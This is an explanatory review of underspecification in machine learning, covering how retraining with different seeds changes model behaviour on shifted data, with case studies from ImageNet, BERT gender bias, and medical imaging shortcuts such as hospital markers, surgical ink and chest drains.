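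The ObjectNet results are weaker evidence. The models' accuracies varied by only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 points for BiT, although this was about twice and five times as much, respectively, as on the matching ImageNet categories. ID accuracy was also somewhat more informative, with a rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy of 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. The permutation test gave p-values of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000 (rounded) for BiT, compared with 0.203 and 0.474 on ordinary ImageNet images.

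Pairs of ResNet-50 models also disagreed more often on the new photographs, on 51% of ObjectNet images compared with 16% of ImageNet images. But their average error rate rose too, from 24.1% on ImageNet to 74.1% on ObjectNet, which left more room for disagreement. Disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both datasets. For BiT, this ratio rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.53. Most of the extra disagreement is therefore what one would expect from the extra errors, and it adds little evidence that the models rely on different features.

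The variation between seeds is also tiny compared with the overall loss of accuracy. ResNet-50's average was 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and nearly every copy lost about the same amount. The two datasets cover different categories, so the averages are not strictly comparable, and some ObjectNet labels may be wrong. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an analysis in which a substantial drop remained after allowing for label problems. Retraining alone can't show whether the loss the copies share is structural.

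### Gender shortcuts in BERT

Retraining can also show how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They then compared the scores for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the scores after replacing "a woman" with "a man". A model that does not use gender should, on average, give both versions the same score.

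For each of the 100 models, the researchers correlated this difference in scores with the percentage of women in each profession, according to US labour statistics. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among different types of model.

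Test performance on the two tasks was only weakly related to these correlations (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a model could be accurate without a strong gender shortcut. The pretraining seed also affected the correlations, especially for pronouns, where models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar values.

Fine-tuning large language models can be unstable, so checking their ID performance is especially important. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After the correction for luck, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, the size D'Amour and colleagues used. On such a task, some retrained models are worse even on ID data, so their failures on a stress test would not show underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun models had much closer ID accuracies,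 between 96.0% and 96.5%.

### Why retraining gives only a lower bound

Retrained models are a sample from the near-optimal set, and the full set may contain predictors whose behavior varies far more. If the differences between the retrained models aren't due to chance in the test set, they are therefore a lower bound on the differences within the full set. Adding more models can widen the gap between the best and worst but can't narrow it.

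A small number of retrainings can easily miss rare failures. Suppose that 5% of random seeds produce a model that fails badly at hospital B. The probability that ten retrainings with different seeds produce no such model is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers would need 59 retrainings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) therefore criticise the usual practice of training three to ten models. They trained each of 186 combinations of model and task 100 times. Time series forecasting produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classification. Among the image classifiers, a good average score did not predict consistent results. The tests included no deliberate distribution shift, so they don't show how common bad runs are on OOD data.

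Changing the seed also leaves most of the pipeline untouched. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the seed, from conventional ones, such as standard architectures and default training settings. Developers make conventional choices because they are popular or convenient, without knowing their effects. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying the optimiser, batch size, learning rate and similar choices would reveal a far larger set of near-optimal models. Their BiT experiment is especially limited because all 30 models started from the same pretrained network and inherited any tendency it had to rely on particular features.

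The protocol can therefore show that a pipeline is underspecified, but it cannot show that a pipeline is not.

### Which sources of randomness matter

The protocol assumes that a small arbitrary change will produce a different near-optimal model without much effect on ID performance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* provides a way to check this for three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). The researchers trained groups of 100 models in which only one source varied, and others in which all three did. They then measured the share of test examples on which at least two near-optimal models disagreed.

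On tabular data (data in rows and columns), varying the starting weights generally produced the most disagreement. It also produced the least overlap in the features that appeared most important to the models' predictions. Fewer of these models were close enough to the best one to count as near-optimal, which makes the result more convincing because a smaller group has fewer chances to disagree. Varying all three sources together gave results very similar to varying the starting weights alone.

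On images, the source made much less difference. Accuracy varied little whichever source the researchers changed, yet on CIFAR-10 the near-optimal models were not unanimous on up to about half of the test images. The image and tabular experiments used different architectures, so they don't show whether the type of data or network explains the contrast.

The image results fit the protocol's assumption of equal ID performance well, but the tabular results fit it only in part. On one tabular task, recognising spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 to 1.2 points when only the data order varied. Testers therefore can't assume equal ID performance and may have to discard some models. If they vary only the data order, they may also underestimate how much near-optimal models differ. All the tests used ID data, so they do not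 show which source of variation produces the widest differences after a shift.

Earlier experiments on images disagree about which sources of randomness matter most. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images, whichever source they varied. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had nearly the same effect as varying all the sources together. They argue that training amplifies even tiny differences, so the original source hardly matters. Jordan repeated the experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. By contrast, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that fixing the starting weights made retrained models agree more in most settings, while fixing the data order alone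 did not.

Li and colleagues' bracket experiment did use OOD data, and neither source of randomness clearly dominated. Because the evidence is mixed, the safest way to apply the protocol is to vary every source of randomness at once.

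## Do identically trained medical imaging models behave alike on new cameras and patients?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* applies the retraining protocol to two medical imaging models designed for real use, one for photographs of the retina and one for skin. The researchers trained ten copies of each model that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The evidence of underspecification is fairly good for the retina model but only slight for the skin model.

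### Retinal photographs from an unseen camera

The retina model detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. One of its main uses is to help clinics that are short of doctors, and these clinics may have cameras that were not represented in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using eye photographs from the United States and India. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

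The ten models' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set or on most of the four familiar cameras individually. Chance could explain some of this, because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. The researchers therefore used a z-test to compare the standard deviation of the AUCs on the new camera with that on the standard test set. They estimated the uncertainty of each standard deviation with a jackknife, which recalculates a statistic leaving out one observation at a time. The difference was 2.47 times its standard error (one-sided p = 0.007), so the small number of images is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

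Two of the ten models also had similar calibration on each of the four known cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. But if a clinic refers everyone whose estimated risk is above a fixed threshold to a specialist, it can refer very different numbers of people depending on which of two models it uses, even if both rank patients the same way.

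The z-test accounts for the small number of images, but not for the small number of models. If the AUCs follow a normal distribution, ten models give a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much retrained models vary. The two calibration curves show that such a pair of models exists, but not that such pairs are common. The experiment also included only one unfamiliar camera, so it can't show whether other cameras would cause more or less variation. The new camera's photographs may also have come from different clinics and patients, so the camera might be only part of the cause.

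### Skin conditions across skin types

The second model classifies skin conditions from clinical photographs. D'Amour and colleagues split the test set by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and measured the accuracy of ten retrained versions of the model on each type. Accuracy varied more between versions on individual skin types than on the whole test set, particularly on types II and IV. Some versions would therefore have looked less fair than others, although they all came from the same pipeline.

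To allow for chance variation in the smaller groups, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and calculated how much accuracy varied between models on these random groups. The p-value estimates how often a random group of the same size would show at least as much variation as the real one.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
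| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows more variation than chance would readily explain, and that evidence is weak. If the four tests were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The researchers call the results exploratory.

The high p-values for types II and V do not show that the models behave alike on those patients. With 109 images, a single image changes a model's accuracy by almost a percentage point, so the test could only have detected a large difference. The researchers would need many more photographs of type V skin to find out whether retrained models differ on it.

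### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

A larger test comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small patches of microscope images of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals. Models must predict whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches in each part of the dataset contain tumour tissue there, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth supplies an OOD validation set, which developers can use to choose between models. *WILDS* uses the fifth hospital for the final test because its images looked the most distinctive. Much of the difference between hospitals comes from how they stain the tissue.

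The same network, DenseNet-121, was trained from ten random seeds. The training settings and stopping point were chosen in two ways, with the OOD validation set and with ID data. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between seeds in percentage points.

| Data used for model selection | Training hospitals | Unseen test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| OOD validation hospital | 93.2% (5.2) | 70.3% (6.4) |
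| ID validation data | 98.7% (0.1) | 65.8% (4.9) |

In the first row, the models vary almost as much on familiar hospitals as on the new one. *WILDS* reports a similar pattern in most of its other datasets. Excluding two datasets whose out-of-distribution (OOD) scores came from small subgroups, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 on in-distribution data. The paper suggests that the benchmark's multiple training sources and OOD validation sets may have reduced underspecification.

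The second row is the better test for Camelyon17, however, because only those models perform about equally well on ID data. Their accuracies vary about 50 times as much at the unseen hospital as at the familiar ones. Teney and colleagues also conclude from the variation between seeds that the task is severely underspecified when a model learns only from the standard training images.

Camelyon17 is an extreme case within the benchmark. With the same selection method, the standard deviation for a satellite-image task was 0.5 points on ID data and 0.8 on OOD data. For an animal-recognition task using photographs from automatic cameras, it was 2.0 points on ID data and only 0.6 on OOD data. Each of these standard deviations comes from only three seeds.

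The number of patches also makes the Camelyon17 results look more precise than they are. The test hospital's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so a few unusual slides could account for much of the variation between seeds. The in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The in-distribution and test hospital results therefore differ in both hospital and whether the slides were seen in training, and the models might vary by more than 0.1 points on new patients at the training hospitals.

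Models do worse on the new hospital's images partly because they weren't trained on any of them. When the creators moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The standard deviation between seeds also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points, so the result of any one training run was no more predictable.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports an even wider range on the same task. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. But these models differed in architecture as well as seed, so retraining alone might not produce so wide a range. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a more recent run of the DenseNet-121 baseline reached 96.6% ID accuracy, but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals. Given the variation the benchmark's creators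 found, another seed could easily have moved the lower figure by five points in either direction.

### Redrawing the training data

Models can also vary because they learn from different patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays from the University of Chicago. Its AUC was 0.76 on 1,972 test patients from the original dataset but 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. The second set overlapped with the first in time but continued for almost a year longer, to January 2022. Earlier work examined age, sex, immunisation, severity, imaging equipment and date, but none explained the fall.

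The researchers drew 200 samples with replacement from the original training and validation patients, so in each sample some patients appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated the last phase of training on each sample and tested all 200 models on the same two test sets. The average AUC was 0.71 on the original test set (standard deviation 0.013, range 0.66 to 0.73) and 0.66 on the second (standard deviation 0.009, range 0.63 to 0.68).

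Shenouda and colleagues conclude that a lucky split of the data may have produced the original 0.76. They point out that the lowest of the 200 AUCs on the original test set, 0.66, was not significantly different from the 0.67 on the second set. This is weak evidence, because it compares the worst of 200 models with a single result. The new models were also trained on samples drawn with replacement, each containing only about 63% of the original patients, which could explain some of the fall from 0.76 to 0.71. The test patients never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the original test set happened to be easy.

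On average, the models still did worse on the second set, by 0.05 rather than 0.09. The second set may be harder. A model retrained on patients from that set reached an AUC of only 0.61 on other patients in it, although it had less training data than the original model.

When only the random seed changes, differences between the resulting models show what the training data left undetermined. A new sample of patients also changes the evidence the model learns from, so some of the resulting variation is ordinary sampling error, which, unlike underspecification, reliably shrinks as the number of patients grows. The Chicago experiment can't separate sampling error from underspecification. Its models also varied less on the second set than on the original test set, whereas underspecification would typically produce more variation after a shift.

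Developers can measure the effects of the random seed and the training data separately by changing one while holding the other fixed. Neither effect is negligible in general. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that, in high-capacity models, randomness in training can change individual predictions about as much as resampling the training data.

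### Claims that one model beats another

Papers on medical imaging often claim that a new method beats an older one after training each once. If retraining the same method changes its score, the better score may be due to a lucky random seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculate how large a lead has to be to rule this out. They extend a statistical model by Christodoulou and colleagues, who had estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers (on outlining structures, such as tumours, in images) made claims of superiority that had more than a 5% probability of being false.

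For segmentation, the model compares the methods' average Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose method A leads method B by d on n test images. The model takes the probability that A is really no better than B to be the probability that a variable with a t-distribution (n − 1 degrees of freedom) exceeds d/SE. SE is the standard error of the difference. If both methods have the same variability, it satisfies

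SE² = 2s²(1 − r)/n + 2δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the Dice score from image to image, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The first term was already in the earlier model and shrinks as the test set grows. The second is the addition for underspecification, and no number of test images reduces it.

Sanchez and colleagues use s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01. With these values, the formula gives the following minimum leads, in points of 0.01 Dice, for keeping the probability of a false claim below 5%.

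| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

A lead of one point would have about a 24% probability of being false even with unlimited test images. The paper's rule of thumb is that a lead should exceed three points of Dice score or accuracy, and four points of Dice score when there are fewer than 100 test images. For classification, the paper instead simulates both models' correct and incorrect answers and adds random variation to their accuracies. In that simulation, even a six-point lead is not enough with fewer than 300 test cases.

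These margins depend heavily on δ. Sanchez and colleagues set it to 0.01, a typical value from earlier retraining studies in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Those studies used small test sets, and the highest value came from a task with 91 test cases. Jordan's work on image classifiers suggests that with so few cases, much of the variation between seeds could come from chance in which cases the test set includes. The first term of the formula already covers this noise, so the formula may count some of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, so their margins may be too strict there, but they add that variation within subgroups could remain large.

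Whether to include δ depends on the claim. A claim that one architecture or training method is better than another should hold for new seeds, so it requires δ. A hospital choosing between two finished models will run exactly those models, so it can omit δ and only needs to compare them on enough of its own patients.

In several recent comparisons, one model led another by far less than three points, and the lead did not hold when the models were retrained with different random seeds. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), ResNet50 beat DenseNet121 by 0.43 points of balanced accuracy with one seed but lost by 0.39 and 0.42 points with two others. *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement* proposes a model for outlining skin lesions and trains it with three seeds.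 The model's average lead over the standard U-Net was 0.0010 on the Dice scale, while the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0011. With one of the seeds, it lost to both older models.

Larger differences are possible on smaller tasks. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The model's AUC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961 over five seeds. The paper's main table gives the result for the best seed, but the paper uses the average, 0.934, as its estimate of expected performance. Reporting only the best seed would have overstated expected performance by 0.027.

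All three of these comparisons used ordinary test sets. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* examines the effect of seeds on external data, using brain scans from the BraTS-Africa dataset. It compares two systems for outlining brain tumours, one of which first uses a detector to locate the tumour. For the tumour core, changing only the detector's seed changed the results as much as switching systems did. For the whole tumour, the effect of the seed was far smaller than the gap between the systems, so a single run would have been a reasonable basis for comparing them on the whole tumour but not on the core.

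### Results for individual patients

Lockfisch and colleagues measured how often two of their retrained models disagreed about the same case, using five kinds of medical image. The table gives the results on in-distribution test data, and each range covers four architectures.

| Type of image | Cases on which two retrained models disagree |
|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.4–0.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 2.7–4.0% |
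| Retinal scans (OCT) | 4.1–6.1% |
| Abdominal CT | 3.7–6.7% |
| Breast ultrasound | 7.1–10.6% |

The highest pairwise figure, 10.6%, is for breast ultrasound, where the same 50 models were not unanimous on half of the cases. The pairwise figure is more relevant to a hospital that replaces one model with a retrained copy, because it estimates how many results would change.

Models can agree and still be wrong. On retinal scans, ConvNeXt models were wrong on 8.6% of cases on average, but two of them disagreed on only 4.1%, so they must have shared many of their errors. Lockfisch and colleagues also found some chest X-rays that the models consistently misclassified, and comparing the predictions of retrained models would not flag these cases as doubtful.

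A new version of a model can also change which patients get unstable results while barely changing the overall figures. When the researchers replaced a small chest X-ray network with a larger one, average accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the share of cases on which every copy agreed rose by 0.1 points, but 5.2% of cases moved between the stable and unstable groups.

Many clinical models estimate a patient's risk rather than give a diagnosis, and a small change in that estimate matters most near the threshold for treatment. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* proposes two measurements for each patient: the width of the interval that the estimated risk covers over repeated retrainings, and the decision flip rate, which is how often retraining moves that estimate across a chosen threshold and so changes the recommendation. The paper finds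 that models with similar overall performance can differ considerably in how stable their individual predictions are.

The Camelyon17 results imply a minimum rate at which two identically trained models disagree at a new hospital. If one model is right on 70% of patches and another on 64%, they must disagree on at least 6%. If accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, two randomly chosen models differ in accuracy by 5.5 points on average, so on average they disagree on at least 5.5% of the unseen hospital's patches. The same calculation for the training hospitals gives about 0.1%. Both true rates could be much higher, because two models with identical accuracy may make mistakes on different patches.

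## Which spurious features do medical imaging models use, and what do they cost?

Retraining a model shows how much its behaviour on new data varies, but not which features cause the variation. To study individual shortcuts, researchers choose a feature that a model seems to rely on, such as a marker on an X-ray, and measure how well the model performs when that feature no longer matches the diagnosis.

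Most of the best-known studies did not compare models that differ only in their random seed, so they can't show directly whether a failure was structural or due to underspecification. The training data can still strongly suggest which it was, because a failure is structural if the spurious feature carries information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image lacks.

### Hospital identity in pneumonia models

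In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on data from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each one on new patients from the same source and from elsewhere.

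| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five external results were significantly worse than the internal ones. The other two came from testing the single-hospital models on data from Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop in performance.

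The AUC of 0.931 overstates how well the joint model detects pneumonia. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the models trained on one hospital alone. The pooled AUC was higher because Mount Sinai X-rays were almost 30 times as likely as NIH X-rays to have a pneumonia label, so a model could raise its AUC by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

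Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heatmaps showed that it often used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

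To test whether the pneumonia models used this information, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied from cohort to cohort.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
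| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The models did better internally as the gap in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals widened, but they did no better on the Indiana data. This suggests a structural failure. In the two most unequal cohorts, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.76, higher than the 0.739 the network achieved when the hospital was uninformative. The best predictor for such a cohort must therefore use the hospital. Zech and colleagues did not compare retrained models, so their experiment can't show whether the random seed also affects how heavily a model relies on the hospital.

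The experiment gives much better evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal results than that it harmed patients in Indiana. The internal AUC rose by up to 0.16, while the confidence intervals for Indiana all overlap. In the original data, the joint model had the highest AUC in Indiana of the three, although its confidence interval was also wide. The best-supported consequence is that developers would have expected an AUC of 0.93 from a model that achieves about 0.8.

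Hospital identity can't explain why the single-hospital models also did worse elsewhere, because it never varied in their training data. Differences between the hospitals' patients and labels may be responsible. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive for pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The single-hospital models were also badly calibrated elsewhere, with calibration slopes (ideally 1) of 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

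A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts of this kind. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told the two departments' images apart with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the department was a weak clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the visible differences, such as inverted colours in the stored emergency images, only when they later inspected the images manually.

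### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

In early 2020, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type to see what they had learned.

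The researchers assembled two datasets. The NIH-based one combined negative X-rays from the NIH with 408 positive ones that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. The Valencia dataset drew all its images from one region of Spain, which was meant to make it cleaner, but its negatives came from a single hospital, while its positives came from several hospitals and a later period.

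Models trained on the NIH-based dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Models trained on the Valencia dataset also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the NIH-based one, so drawing both classes from one region did not remove the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the poor generalisation. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, generalised no better, so the size of the network was not the cause. The datasets also defined positive cases differently. Many Valencia labels came from laboratory tests alone, and some of those patients may have had no visible signs of disease. But the performance gap remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

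They then used three methods to find the features responsible. The first was a saliency map, which assigns each pixel an importance for the model's output. Their version, called Expected Gradients, blends the image x with a comparison image x′ and records how sensitive the output f is to each pixel along the way. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where E is an average over randomly chosen COVID-negative training images x′ and blending proportions α between 0 and 1. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted left and right markers, along with arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

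The second method used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. These networks learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but often also altered the markers and the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. The alterations therefore included features the classifiers used, but this method can't identify which ones, because genuine and spurious features changed together.

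Editing single features by hand avoids this ambiguity. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, which divides the odds by almost 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures describe individual images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but not how often it decides the diagnosis.

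The failure was probably partly structural, because the best ID predictor has to identify an image's source. The source always predicts the label correctly, whereas some infected patients' lungs look normal on an X-ray. The failure was probably also underspecified, because markers, borders and shoulder position can all reveal the source, and nothing in the training data determines which of them a model should use. Two retrained models could therefore fail on different patients at a new hospital.

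DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that randomness in training could produce "a whole range of models" from the same published instructions, and the team audited hundreds of models to allow for this. In the preprint, however, each repetition also used a new random split of most of the data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the random seed.

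Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, measured how much a badly chosen source of negatives can reduce a model's performance on external images. They first trained COVID-19 detectors on positives and negatives from similar sources in Valencia. They then added the single-hospital negatives that DeGrave's team had used, which made the training set more than ten times larger. On the same external images, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with one training method and from 0.78 to 0.71 with another. Each AUC is based on the averaged predictions of five networks, so one unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the drop. The averaging also hides how much the five networks differed.

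### Image contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop out a marker, but other differences between sources affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. These properties are hard to remove because signs of disease also consist of differences in brightness between neighbouring areas.

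Their method tests a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two classes and altered the contrast of one class. No patient in either class had a disease, so a network trained to tell the classes apart could learn only the difference in contrast. They trained a second detector, for sharpness, in the same way.

Each detector had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in the United States, which had collected positives and negatives at the same sites over the same months. On the original images, the detector's AUC for COVID-19 had to be close to 0.5, which would show that it wasn't responding to the disease. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, the AUC had to be close to 1.

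The researchers then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a popular public dataset. The sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an internal AUC of 1.00, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three curated external datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had a lower internal AUC of 0.78, but a higher AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 on the same external datasets.

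The comparison suggests a structural failure. If the lungs alone allow an AUC of only about 0.78, a perfect score requires other information, and the best predictor for COVIDx would use it. This inference is uncertain because patients in COVIDx may have had more obvious disease, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare retrained versions of the two diagnostic models. They also can't attribute the whole loss to contrast and sharpness, since the COVIDx images may differ in markers and positioning too.

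A developer who used synthetic images to enlarge only one class would also give the model a shortcut. The contrast detector distinguished real X-rays from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed.

### Surgical ink beside moles

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019) studied how these markings affect a skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Pohjonen and colleagues, the classifier had learned to associate the markings with melanoma, which raised its false-positive rate by 40 percentage points.

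We can't tell from one finished classifier whether retraining would have produced a model that ignores the ink. Either kind of failure is plausible. A doctor can examine a patient for things a photograph leaves out, such as how the mole feels. If the ink reflects that knowledge, it improves ID predictions and the best predictor has to use it. If doctors marked only moles that already looked malignant in the photograph, the ink would add nothing, and a model that ignored it could have scored just as well.

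The risk also depends on which patients the dataset includes. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* used a network to tell invasive melanomas from earlier ones, and kept photographs with surgical markings because every lesion needed removal and none was benign. The markings were therefore less likely to reveal the diagnosis, though doctors might still have outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

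### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A model can also rely on a sign of treatment. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 model trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.

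The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the cases had drains. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. The model performed worst on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

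The model had learned more than the presence of a drain, because it still had an AUC of 0.77 for patients without one. A pure drain detector could not identify a pneumothorax in those patients. Part of the gap may also arise because an untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see. Erasing the drains from the images and retesting the model would have helped separate the two explanations.

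A chest drain is easy to see and correlates with the pneumothorax label, so the best predictor for the NIH data probably uses it, which would make the reliance structural. But the best predictor would also recognise an untreated pneumothorax as well as the images allow, and this model may not have done so. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested one pretrained model, so they can't show whether other models with the same overall AUC would have done better on untreated patients.

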